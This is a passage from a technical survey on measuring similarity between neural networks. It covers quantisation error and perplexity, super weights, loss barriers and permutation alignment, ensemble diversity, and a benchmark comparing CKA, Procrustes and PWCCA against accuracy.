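| 3.25 | 88 | 4.1 | 1.50 | 5.0 |

Between the first two rows, the rise in perplexity is proportional to the squared error, but at 3.25 bits it is roughly a fifth larger than proportionality would give. On a plot of total perplexity, the gap is only about 0.27 out of 7.11, so the relation probably starts to depart from proportionality a little before the predictions visibly fail.

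The coefficients differ a good deal between layers, which a single Euclidean distance over the whole network would not capture. When Malinovskii and colleagues used the coefficients to give sensitive layers more bits, while keeping the average at 3.25 bits, perplexity fell from 7.11 to 6.36.

### Why error without a preferred direction gives a straight line

The third assumption is stronger than it needs to be if the error is equally likely to point in any direction. Let H be the Hessian for one layer and δ the error in its weights. The quadratic term is ½δᵀHδ, and its average over all directions of δ is

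½ · (average diagonal entry of H) · ‖δ‖²

For an error in a random direction, the average change in squared output depends only on the error's length, even if some weights matter far more than others. In the previous section's example with diag(100, 0.01), a step of 0.1 changes the squared output by 1 along one axis and by 0.0001 along the other. The average over random directions is about 0.5, and doubling the step raises it to about 2. The effects of individual steps vary widely around the average when there are two weights, but they vary little when there are millions, unless a few directions dominate H. Interactions between layers also average out if the errors in different layers are independent and have an average of zero.

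HIGGS, the method that Malinovskii and colleagues tested, should help meet this condition. It randomly rotates each group of weights before rounding, and undoing the rotation spreads each rounding error over the whole group.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) gives evidence that other compression methods behave like undirected noise too. The study covers 802 altered copies of 19 open models and nine kinds of alteration, including quantisation, pruning (setting weights to zero), removing layers, and adding random noise to the weights. At a given KL divergence from the original, the other alterations changed the gap between the two most probable tokens by 0.915 to 1.005 times as much as random noise did. This comparison holds KL divergence fixed, so it does not show that equal weight errors lead to equal KL divergence.

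Weight error and output error often don't match, because some methods choose the direction of the error. GPTQ, a widely used method, runs sample text through the model and adjusts the rounded weights so that each layer's output changes as little as possible. Round-to-nearest gives the smallest possible weight error on a fixed grid, yet GPTQ gives clearly better models, so here a larger weight error goes with a smaller loss. Malinovskii and colleagues accordingly say that their theorem does not directly apply to such methods. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) gives the condition for the two kinds of error to match, which is that the layer's inputs are equally strong in every direction.

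*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the error that arises in a layer to the size of the weight error, the strength of the signal for the task, and how closely the weight error aligns with the activations for that task. Later layers can then amplify or dampen the resulting error. *FAMPWQ* (2026) uses Fisher information to score the layers of LLaMA-7B and reports Pearson correlations above 0.5 between these scores and the rise in perplexity from simulated 4-bit error. The scores track the rise in perplexity, but loosely, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

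### Where the relation breaks

The break at around 3 bits is specific to HIGGS, because where the break falls depends on the size of the error, and cruder rounding produces more error at the same number of bits. In Felicio's data, the small-error regime lasts until the KL divergence reaches about 0.25 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). With round-to-nearest, the 5- to 8-bit models and most 4-bit models stay below that threshold, but some 4-bit models are well above it.

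Quantizing to 2 bits causes a different kind of damage. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) tested how well models recall facts. At 4 bits, the correct answer slipped down the ranking of possible next tokens but typically stayed in the top five. At 2 bits, accuracy fell to zero and the correct answer's rank fell into the thousands. Felicio found that 94–100% of the most probable tokens changed at 2 bits. A quadratic expansion around the original model cannot describe changes this large.

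Adding up errors layer by layer can also rank two compressed models in the wrong order. *EvoPress* (Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2024) removed whole blocks from Llama-3-8B, which had a perplexity of 5.54 on WikiText-2. Removing one set of blocks raised the perplexity to 188, but removing the same set plus some others raised it only to 24. Any measure that adds a positive error for each removed block would rate the second model as worse. Removing a block is a large change, though, and it gives later blocks inputs unlike those in training, so the errors are neither small nor independent.

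### One weight that ruins the model

A change can also be tiny in weight space and still destroy the model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero, and compared the result with setting 7,000 other very large weights to zero:

| Weights set to zero | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
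| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| One "super weight" | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| 7,000 other large weights | 6.08 | 69.2% |

Some of the 7,000 are larger than the super weight, so the nearly harmless change is the bigger one by Euclidean distance.

The super weight sits in an early layer, where it multiplies an already large activation and produces an enormous one. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, bring this activation to every later layer. Without the super weight, the model gives far more probability to common words and punctuation. After the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the enormous activation brought average accuracy back only to 50.1%, so losing that activation accounts for just part of the damage.

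This violates the theorem's third assumption, that every weight in a layer has the same curvature. Setting one weight to zero puts the whole error on one diagonal entry of the Hessian, and that entry is evidently huge for the super weight. It also changes the weight by its full magnitude, so the quadratic expansion may fail. The experiment cannot separate these two causes.

The theorem can still make good predictions for a model that has super weights. The matrix has about 45 million weights, so if the error is spread evenly, only about one part in 45 million of the squared error falls on the super weight. The danger is a quantiser that puts a large error on that weight. Yu and colleagues improved round-to-nearest by clipping unusually large weights before rounding and then restoring the super weight at its original precision.

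Super weights occur in more than one model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, removing weights chosen for their size had no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that super weights are not universal, but the evidence is weak. Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for spikes in activations, and a super weight need not be the largest weight, so choosing by size may have missed super weights in these five models.

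### Level accuracy, different answers

OLMo-7B was one of the models that Subramanian and colleagues damaged. Its perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on a set of four-option science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Whether a weight measure tracks a model's output therefore depends heavily on how one measures that output.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that ordinary quantised models can give different answers from the originals even when accuracy barely changes. They compared chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with quantised copies, using six quantisation schemes and seven tasks. Accuracy generally changed by no more than 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The flip rate understates disagreement because it excludes changes from one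 wrong answer to another, which would raise the figures by another 20–40%.

The gains nearly cancel the losses because wrong answers change more often than right ones, which offsets the changes that only replace one wrong answer with another. Wrong answers change more easily because the margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices, tends to be smaller when the model is wrong. In a 4-bit copy of the largest Llama 2 chat model, 5.0% of right answers and 13.2% of wrong answers changed on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. If a model with these rates originally got 600 of 1,000 questions right, its copy would lose 30 right answers. About 53 wrong answers would change, and if 40% of them became right, the copy would gain 21. Accuracy would fall by less than one point, although about 83 answers would be different.

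Perplexity, the output measure in the linearity theorem, has a similar weakness. It compares each model with the text, not with the other model, so higher probabilities on some tokens can offset lower ones on others. If p and q are the probabilities that the original and the copy assign to each token, the rise in log perplexity is the average of log[p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] over the tokens in the text. KL divergence averages the same quantity over tokens that the original model would produce, so the two measures would agree on average if the original had generated the text. On human-written text, perplexity can stay level or fall while the outputs change.

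The theorem's layer coefficients also seem to work when fitted to KL divergence. Malinovskii and colleagues fitted them this way on random tokens instead of real text. Choosing bit widths with these coefficients gave a perplexity of 6.39 at 3.25 bits, compared with 6.36 for coefficients fitted to perplexity.

KL in turn tracks changed answers closely. On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.981 between KL and flips. Felicio found that, for a given model and set of texts, the share of most probable next tokens that change grows roughly as the square root of KL. If KL grows with the squared weight error, this share should grow in proportion to the weight error. Removing one bit roughly doubles the error, so it should quadruple KL and double the number of changed tokens.

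The conversion from KL to changed tokens varies fourfold between combinations of model and text. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. The copy with the lower KL had more changed tokens in 0.2% of pairs that shared a model and a set of texts, but in 10.8% of pairs across models and texts. Ranking by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, gave the wrong order in 1.3% of pairs across models and texts. Total variation is also close to the share of changed tokens, with a median ratio of 1.05.

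None of these distances shows whether a change is harmful. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added noise to the weights of six models and found that accuracy held steady while KL stayed below 0.01, then fell roughly linearly as KL rose. That pattern may not hold for other kinds of error. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on school mathematics problems. Both had a KL of 0.10 and nearly the same share of changed tokens, yet one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports a similar problem with perplexity when activations are rounded instead of weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, real rounding error and random noise of the same overall size led to perplexities only 0.1 apart, but the noise made the model lose more than twice as many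 of the answers it had previously got right.

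## Networks trained separately from different starting points

A quantised model keeps the original's hidden units in the same order, and training rarely reorders the units of a single network. Two networks that start from different random weights have no common order. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared the two situations in *Deep Ensembles* to explain why a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, works so well. Averaging helps most when the networks make different mistakes.

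"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" compares networks of three convolutional architectures trained on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, using cosine similarity for weights and disagreement for outputs. Versions saved during a single training run had similar weights and outputs. Final networks from different runs had a cosine similarity close to 0 and disagreed much more often. The outputs also differed more between runs on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs unlike the CIFAR-10 images, where the average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.384 between separate runs and 0.153 between versions from one run.

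Weights and predictions therefore sort the pairs into the same two groups. A high correlation over the whole collection would mostly show that weights can be used to tell whether two networks come from the same run. Among networks from different runs, the cosine varies too little to be much use for ranking pairs. Two random vectors with a million independent entries, averaging zero, typically have a cosine within about 0.001 of zero. If they have the same length, the distance between them is within about 0.1% of √2 times that length. In *Hyper-Representations*, a thesis on learning from collections of networks, Schürholt (2024) raises this as a general problem for weight distance, since most networks start from random weights of this kind.

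Fort and colleagues also worked out how often two classifiers would disagree if their mistakes were unrelated. With accuracies a and b and C possible labels, the expected disagreement is

d = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − b)·(C − 2)/(C − 1)

The first two terms cover inputs that only one network gets right, and the last covers inputs on which both are wrong but give different labels. For two networks with 90% accuracy and ten labels, d is 18.9%. Real networks disagreed less than the formula predicts, even when trained from separate starting points, so they share some of their mistakes. The random starting weights contributed more to the disagreement than the random order of the training images did.

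### Loss barriers

Another way to compare two networks is to mix their weights in varying proportions and see whether the mixtures still work. For networks A and B, the mixtures lie on the straight line

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)·θ_A + λ·θ_B

with λ running from 0 to 1. The loss L is the measure of error that training reduces. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, use the standard definition of a loss barrier for two networks with about the same loss:

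barrier = (highest L(θ(λ)) on the line) − ½·[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

Two networks are linearly mode-connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. Measuring the barrier tests whether the networks are functionally compatible, but it requires data and forward passes, so it takes more compute than measuring Euclidean distance.

The four-weight network shows how a barrier can arise between two networks that compute the same function. The original has weights (1, −1, 2, 1), and swapping its hidden units gives (−1, 1, 1, 2). The network halfway between them has weights (0, 0, 1.5, 1.5) and outputs 0 for every input.

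The 50 models in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* show the same thing at a larger scale. Each has about 500,000 weights and sorts elliptic curves, a family of cubic equations, into two groups using 128 numbers computed from the curve. The paper defines a pair's barrier as 1 minus the lowest accuracy among mixtures at 21 evenly spaced values of λ. Across the 1,225 pairs, barriers ranged from 0.18 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.556, so no pair was linearly mode-connected. The lowest accuracy averaged 44% and was 11% for the worst pair, while guessing would score about 50% because the two groups of curves are nearly equal in size.

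Yet these same models agreed on 99.2% of test cases on average. Much of this agreement follows from their accuracy. They were wrong on about 0.9% of curves, so two of them could disagree on at most about 1.8%, and the formula from Fort and colleagues gives nearly the same figure for unrelated mistakes. They actually disagreed on 0.8%, which implies that a typical pair shared slightly over half of its mistakes. All 50 models also gave more attention to the inputs at prime-numbered positions, so some of their internal workings were similar too.

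On CIFAR-10, networks with weights at right angles disagreed considerably, while networks in the number-theory task almost never disagreed despite large barriers between them. Without alignment, a cosine near zero or a large barrier is therefore weak evidence of how differently two separately trained networks behave. The transformer study attributes the barriers to weight symmetries but did not try to align its models. The explanation is plausible, but only an alignment that removed the barriers would confirm it.

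Two networks can be connected by a path without a barrier and still produce different outputs. Fort and colleagues found a curved path through weight space between two separately trained networks along which accuracy stayed fairly constant but the predictions changed considerably.

Barriers can also arise between networks that start out almost identical. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network for a while, copied it, slightly changed the copy's weights, and then trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight very early in training was enough to produce a barrier between the final networks, but the same change made later was not. Euclidean distance correlated strongly with barrier height in some of their experiments but not in general, so distance is an unreliable guide even to whether two sets of weights can be mixed.

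### Reordering the hidden units

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that barriers between separately trained networks often shrink or disappear after alignment. The best-known alignment method, the weight matching of Ainsworth and colleagues, keeps network A fixed and reorders network B's hidden units to minimize the squared distance between the two weight vectors. Reordering does not change the length of B's vector, so minimizing this distance is equivalent to maximizing the dot product of the two vectors.

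With one hidden layer, the method gives a score to every pairing of a unit in A with a unit in B. The score is the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights. For the four-weight network and its swapped twin, the scores are:

| | Twin's unit 1 (in −1, out 1) | Twin's unit 2 (in 1, out 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original's unit 1 (in 1, out 2) | −1 + 2 = 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
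| Original's unit 2 (in −1, out 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 + 2 = 1 |

Keeping the twin's order gives a total of 1 + 1 = 2, and swapping its units gives 5 + 2 = 7. The method therefore swaps them, which raises the cosine from 2/7 to 1. Finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total is a linear assignment problem. Standard algorithms solve it exactly without trying every order, even for layers with hundreds of units.

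Deeper networks are harder because reordering one layer also reorders the inputs to the next, so the best order for each layer depends on its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the joint problem is NP-hard with two or more hidden layers, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. They use an approximation instead:

1. Start with B's units in their existing order.
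2. Go through the hidden layers in random order.
3. At each layer, hold the order of all other layers fixed, compute the score table, solve the assignment problem, and reorder the units accordingly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the order stops changing.

No step can lower the total score, so the procedure always ends. It may end at an order that no change to a single layer would improve, even though a better order exists. For this reason, *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) treats the matched cosine as a lower bound on the best possible cosine when using it to check whether generated networks merely copy existing ones. In a handful of tests, Ainsworth and colleagues shuffled a network's units at random, and the method recovered the original order within three or four passes. This is easier than matching separately trained networks, because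 a perfect match is certain to exist.

Weight matching is fast and needs no data. It took 3 seconds for a network with three layers of 512 units and 33 seconds for ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier. The main alternative, activation matching, pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs. It can solve each layer separately but requires data. It reduced barriers by about as much as weight matching did. A third method, which learns the order of the units by reducing the loss of the averaged network, reduced them slightly more but took much more computation.

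Matching removed the barrier between two networks trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a barrier remained between ResNet20 classifiers of standard width, but it shrank to zero as Ainsworth and colleagues widened the layers. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. The method also failed on networks early in training and on some trained with an unsuitable learning rate.

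A barrier that remains after matching is hard to interpret. There are far too many orders to check them all, so the search may have missed one that would remove the barrier. Alternatively, no such order may exist.

### What reordering cannot undo

Ainsworth and colleagues built a small example in which reordering the units cannot remove the barrier between two networks. The task is to classify points in a square as positive when x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Both networks have two hidden layers of two units and classify every point correctly. One tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, while the other tests them in the opposite order. All four possible reorderings leave a barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so the example does not show how often training produces such pairs.

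Weight matching also does not correct for the scaling symmetry. The rescaled version of the four-weight network, (10, −1, 0.2, 1), already has its units in the best order, so matching leaves its distance from the original at about 9.2.

Transformers have more symmetries that permutation cannot remove, including the interchangeable query and key matrices described earlier. A similar freedom applies to the matrices that determine what an attention head passes on. The skip connections add another, because one can rotate the vector that they carry through the network and undo the rotation in the surrounding weights. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, handle each of these in a different way:

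- For attention, they compare the products of the paired matrices, which are the same however one splits them, and match the heads by solving an assignment problem.
- For the skip connections, they find a single best rotation for the whole network. The calculation is the one behind orthogonal Procrustes distance, applied to weights instead of activations.
- For the remaining layers, they reorder units as Ainsworth and colleagues do.

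Researchers can then refine the chosen transformations by training them to reduce the loss. With this wider set, which goes beyond permutations, they found the first low and zero barriers between separately trained vision transformers and between separately trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model. A barrier that remains after permutation alone can therefore reflect an incomplete alignment rather than a real incompatibility. But training an alignment on the loss requires data and many forward passes, which gives up the main advantages of comparing weights.

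### Weight similarity against CKA

Even after two networks are well aligned, the remaining distance between their weights may not track anything useful. Schürholt tested this on collections of small and medium-sized convolutional networks and of ResNet-18s, which are 18-layer image classifiers. The networks in each collection differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. He aligned them by weight matching, then measured how weight similarity correlated with CKA across all pairs.

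The absolute correlations ranged from 0.1 to 0.78 and were weaker for larger models and harder tasks. When he added reordered copies of the networks to a collection of 15, the correlation fell to near zero. This is expected because reordering leaves CKA unchanged but can move the weights as far apart as those of unrelated networks. Adding more separately trained networks also weakened the correlation. So did adding random noise to the weights, but more gradually.

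The range from 0.1 to 0.78 is hard to interpret, partly because absolute values hide the sign. A correlation of −0.5, meaning that networks with more similar weights have less similar activations, would count as 0.5. Schürholt also converts Euclidean distance d into a similarity as exp(−d²), which turns distances of 4 and 5 into about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹¹. This would not affect a rank correlation, but a Pearson correlation would depend almost entirely on the closest few pairs.

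A larger problem is that Schürholt calls CKA a measure of "behavioral similarity". He defines a model's behaviour as its output but allows the term to include its internal activations, which CKA compares here. The experiment therefore tests weight similarity against representational similarity, and neither measures outputs directly. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that representational and functional scores need not correlate, so even a correlation of 0.78 would not show that weight similarity tracks outputs.

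*Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) comes closer to comparing behaviour, because it applies CKA to the outputs of networks with different starting weights. It uses altered training images, since networks that fit the original images perfectly would look alike on them simply because they had learned the same labels. CKA is still an odd choice for outputs. If a classifier always swapped the probabilities of "cat" and "dog", it would have a CKA of 1 with the original, even though the two would disagree on every image that either one labels as a cat or a dog.

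Schürholt's second experiment does use an output measure, accuracy. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's accuracy from its weights and judged it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. R² was above 0.9 on aligned networks but often far below zero on unaligned ones.

Summary statistics of each layer's weights do not depend on the order of the units, so they removed the need for alignment. For small networks trained on MNIST, they predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.989 whether or not the networks were aligned. They were still sensitive to noise, with R² falling to 0.972 at a relative noise level of 0.1 and to −0.119 at 0.3. Weights can thus contain a good deal of information about accuracy within a uniform collection of networks, though predicting accuracy is a more modest goal than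 predicting disagreement.

### Pushing the weights apart

If greater weight distance made networks behave differently, one could improve an ensemble by training its members to have different weights. Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, tried this by adding a term to the training objective that rewards weight vectors at right angles to one another:

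log det(ΘΘᵀ)

Each row of Θ holds one member's weights. For two members with weight vectors of length 1, the term equals log(1 − cos²), which is highest when the cosine between the vectors is 0.

They tested it on three types of ensemble, each with five members. The members of a deep ensemble are fully separate, those of a TreeNet share their early layers, and those of a BatchEnsemble share most of their weights. For comparison, they also tried a term that rewards different outputs on images of random noise. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, and on a version with heavily corrupted images:

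| Ensemble | Added term | Original images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | None | 93.6% | 54.3% |
| Deep ensemble | Different weights | 93.5% | 53.7% |
| Deep ensemble | Different outputs | 93.3% | 57.9% |
| TreeNet | None | 91.9% | 52.3% |
| TreeNet | Different weights | 91.9% | 51.7% |
| TreeNet | Different outputs | 91.6% | 54.5% |
| BatchEnsemble | None | 90.5% | 51.2% |
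| BatchEnsemble | Different weights | 90.7% | 49.9% |
| BatchEnsemble | Different outputs | 90.4% | 54.5% |

Rewarding different outputs raised accuracy on corrupted images in all three ensembles, while rewarding different weights raised it in none. Mehrtens and colleagues also found that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the TreeNet's members was very low when training rewarded different weights. They conclude that distance between weights does not guarantee diverse predictions.

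The findings of Fort and colleagues suggest that the term did so little in the deep ensemble because separately trained networks already have weights nearly at right angles. If the cosine is 0.01, then 1 − cos² is 0.9999, which is already close to its maximum of 1. For deep ensembles, the experiment is therefore a weak test of whether moving the weights further apart would change the predictions.

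BatchEnsemble was a partial exception. Its members share one large weight matrix in each layer, and each member multiplies the entries by its own simple pattern. On CIFAR-10, the weight term reduced calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.097 to 0.022 on original images and from 0.285 to 0.182 on corrupted ones. Mehrtens and colleagues suspect that members of this design can hardly change their weights without changing their function, so pushing the weights apart also pushes the outputs apart. That would fit the role of symmetries elsewhere, but better calibration is only indirect evidence of more diverse predictions. The benefit did not fully carry over to SVHN, where calibration error on original images rose from 0.010 to 0.018 and accuracy on corrupted images fell by one point.

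## A benchmark of similarity scores against accuracy

Weight distance is of little use for ranking separately trained networks, so researchers usually compare the networks' activations instead. The many scores for doing this often give conflicting results. For example, CKA and another score differ on which layers of two networks are most alike. Ding and colleagues tried to resolve such conflicts by checking the scores against accuracy, and later researchers have reused their tests.

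The benchmark uses two terms from statistics, sensitivity and specificity. A similarity score is sensitive if it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific if it doesn't respond to changes that have no such effect. A score needs both properties, because one that never changed would be perfectly specific but useless.

### Projection-weighted CCA

The benchmark compares three scores. Two are CKA, turned into a distance as 1 − CKA, and orthogonal Procrustes distance. The other is projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), which works as follows:

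1. In each network, take a weighted sum of the units in the chosen layer, which gives one number per input. Choose the weights in both networks so that the two lists of numbers correlate as strongly as possible. Call this correlation r₁.
2. Repeat to get r₂, r₃ and so on, each time requiring the new list to be uncorrelated with the earlier lists from the same network.
3. Average the correlations, giving more weight to lists that account for more of the first network's activations.

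The distance is

PWCCA distance = 1 − (Σ αᵢrᵢ) / (Σ αᵢ), where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, aⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th list from the first network, scaled to length 1, aⱼ is the list of activations of that network's unit j, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. Plain CCA gives every correlation the same weight, so a direction in which the activations hardly vary counts as much as the main one. The weighting reduces the influence of such directions, which *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes as noisy, low-variance components. Because the weights come only from the first network, swapping the two networks can change the result.

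If one representation is an invertible linear transformation of the other, every correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. Kornblith and colleagues objected to this property when they proposed CKA.

### Changing the seed and deleting components

Ding and colleagues began with two simple tests on BERT, a family of language models from Google. Such a model usually learns general patterns from a large amount of text during pretraining, then adapts to a particular task during fine-tuning. The tests used pretrained copies of BERT base (12 layers of 768 units) that differed only in their random seeds.

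The specificity test requires a layer to be closer to the same layer in a copy trained from another seed than to distant layers of its own network. PWCCA failed, placing layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of the first model. CKA distinguished the second model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the first, while Procrustes distance could only distinguish layers four or five apart.

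The sensitivity test used probing accuracy. To measure it, a researcher leaves the network unchanged, records a layer's activations on labelled inputs, trains a linear classifier on them, and checks how often that classifier is right on new inputs. The accuracy measures how much information about the labels a linear classifier can extract from the layer, but not whether the network uses that information.

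Ding and colleagues then deleted principal components from the last layer. These are the directions in which the activations vary, ordered from the most variation to the least, and the deletion started with the smallest. The probe had to tell positive from negative film reviews in a dataset called SST-2, where guessing scores 50%. For each score, they noted when the distance from the original layer exceeded the average distance between models with different seeds:

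| Score | Components deleted by then | Probing accuracy (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The CKA distance passed its threshold only when about 23 of the 768 components remained, and by then the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The thresholds differ between scores, so the test checks whether losing information produces a larger distance than changing the seed does. Changing the seed produces only a small CKA distance, which should have made the CKA threshold easy to pass.

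### Why the largest singular values govern CKA

Suppose that two centred representations vary along the same axes and differ only in how much they vary along each. With those axes as coordinates, both become diagonal matrices, with singular values a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, … on the diagonal. The two formulas reduce to

CKA = Σ aᵢ²bᵢ² / (√Σaᵢ⁴ · √Σbᵢ⁴)

squared Procrustes distance = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

where the Procrustes formula applies after scaling each matrix to length 1. CKA depends on products of four singular values, which greatly magnifies the differences between them. Take the representation A = diag(10, 3, 3). Its largest singular value is about three times each of the others, but its fourth power is 10,000 against 81.

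Now compare A with two altered versions. One loses both of its smaller components, and the other keeps all three but has its largest singular value halved:

| Altered version | 1 − CKA | Squared Procrustes distance | PWCCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(10, 0, 0) | 0.008 | 0.159 | 0.375 |
| diag(5, 3, 3) | 0.059 | 0.091 | 0 |

For the first row, CKA is 10,000 / (√10,162 × 100) = 0.992, although the deleted components held 15% of the variance. CKA also scores the halving as a bigger change than the deletion, which is the wrong order for a linear probe. The probe can undo the halving of a component by doubling the weight it gives to that component, but deleting a component destroys whatever information it held. By both Procrustes distance and PWCCA, the deletion is the bigger change.

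When the axes of the two networks differ, the same weighting applies to every pair of components. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the principal components of the two representations, written as lists of length 1 with one entry per input, and let λᵢ and μⱼ be the variances they explain, which are proportional to the squared singular values. Then

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

CKA is a weighted comparison of all pairs of components. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) credits this interpretation to Kornblith and colleagues. If one component explains nearly all the variance in each network, CKA is approximately the squared cosine between those two components. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) found networks in which a few inputs dominated the first component, so a CKA score computed on a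 large set of images can depend mostly on a handful of them. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the top three components largely determined the CKA between neighbouring layers in chat versions of Llama 2.

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced one component at a time in recordings from monkeys' brains with random noise of the same variance, then compared the result with the original. CKA fell by about λₖ²/Σλᵢ², where k is the replaced component, and the similarity score based on Procrustes distance fell by about λₖ/Σλᵢ. For one of the small components of A, CKA would fall by 0.8% and the Procrustes score by 7.6%.

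Cloos and colleagues also started from pure noise and adjusted it until its CKA with the neural recordings was close to 1. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of dots on a screen. Even at the highest CKA scores, a linear classifier identified which of the two they were attending to less accurately from the adjusted noise than from the real recordings. When CKA and Procrustes similarity were optimised together on that dataset, a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse.

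Large components can also reflect the inputs more than the network. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, even a random one. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) added heavy random noise separately to the weights of two copies of an image classifier. The copies' first layers had a CKA of 0.99 on 20 images, while the original classifier and a fine-tuned version of it scored only 0.95. Cui and colleagues then took each network's table of similarities between inputs and subtracted the part that could be predicted from similarities between the raw images. This reduced the noisy pair's score to 0.43 and the related pair's to 0.72. They report that the corrected scores also track out-of-distribution accuracy better than the uncorrected ones.

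### The rank correlations

For the benchmark proper, Ding and colleagues replaced their two simple tests with the rank correlation between each representation's distance from the most accurate one and the gap in accuracy between them. A high correlation requires both sensitivity and specificity, because the distance has to be large where accuracy changes a lot and small where it changes little. The table gives Spearman's rho, averaged over layers where the test treated each layer separately:

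| What varied | Measure of behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Language models** | | | | |
| Layer, pretraining seed | Probe: questions and answers | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Layer, pretraining seed | Probe: film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components, pretraining seed | Probe: film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
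| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| **Image classifiers** | | | | |
| Layer, training seed | Probe: CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Layer, training seed | Probe: SVHN | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Training seed | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

PWCCA has no results for the image classifiers because their layers had more units than there were inputs. (For corrupted images, the paper's summary table lists 0.041 for CKA, but its appendix shows that this is the Kendall's tau for Procrustes.)

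The language probes in the first two rows used all 12 layers of ten BERT models, or 120 representations. The correlations are high, but they are weaker evidence for the scores than they seem, because probing accuracy depends strongly on a layer's depth and only weakly on the seed, and layers further apart in a network tend to have less similar activations. A score that only counted the layers between two representations would probably correlate well with accuracy too. The same caution applies to weight distance measured from an untrained network, where both quantities grew together over time.

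Deleting components is a harder test for CKA, as expected from the diagonal matrices. The gap was widest in the last layer, where CKA scored 0.766, Procrustes 0.932 and PWCCA 0.955.

Ding and colleagues conclude that Procrustes distance is the most consistent of the three. On the six language tests, it came first once and second five times. But its average of 0.580 is only slightly above CKA's 0.557 and PWCCA's 0.544, and a different mix of tests could easily change that order.

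### From probes to the network's own answers

Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a separate classifier trained on a layer's activations. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* shows that several similarity scores can be expressed in terms of what linear classifiers can decode from a representation, so probes are a favourable test for those scores. The remaining tests use the accuracy of whole networks on unfamiliar inputs, though the similarity scores still come from activations on ordinary inputs.

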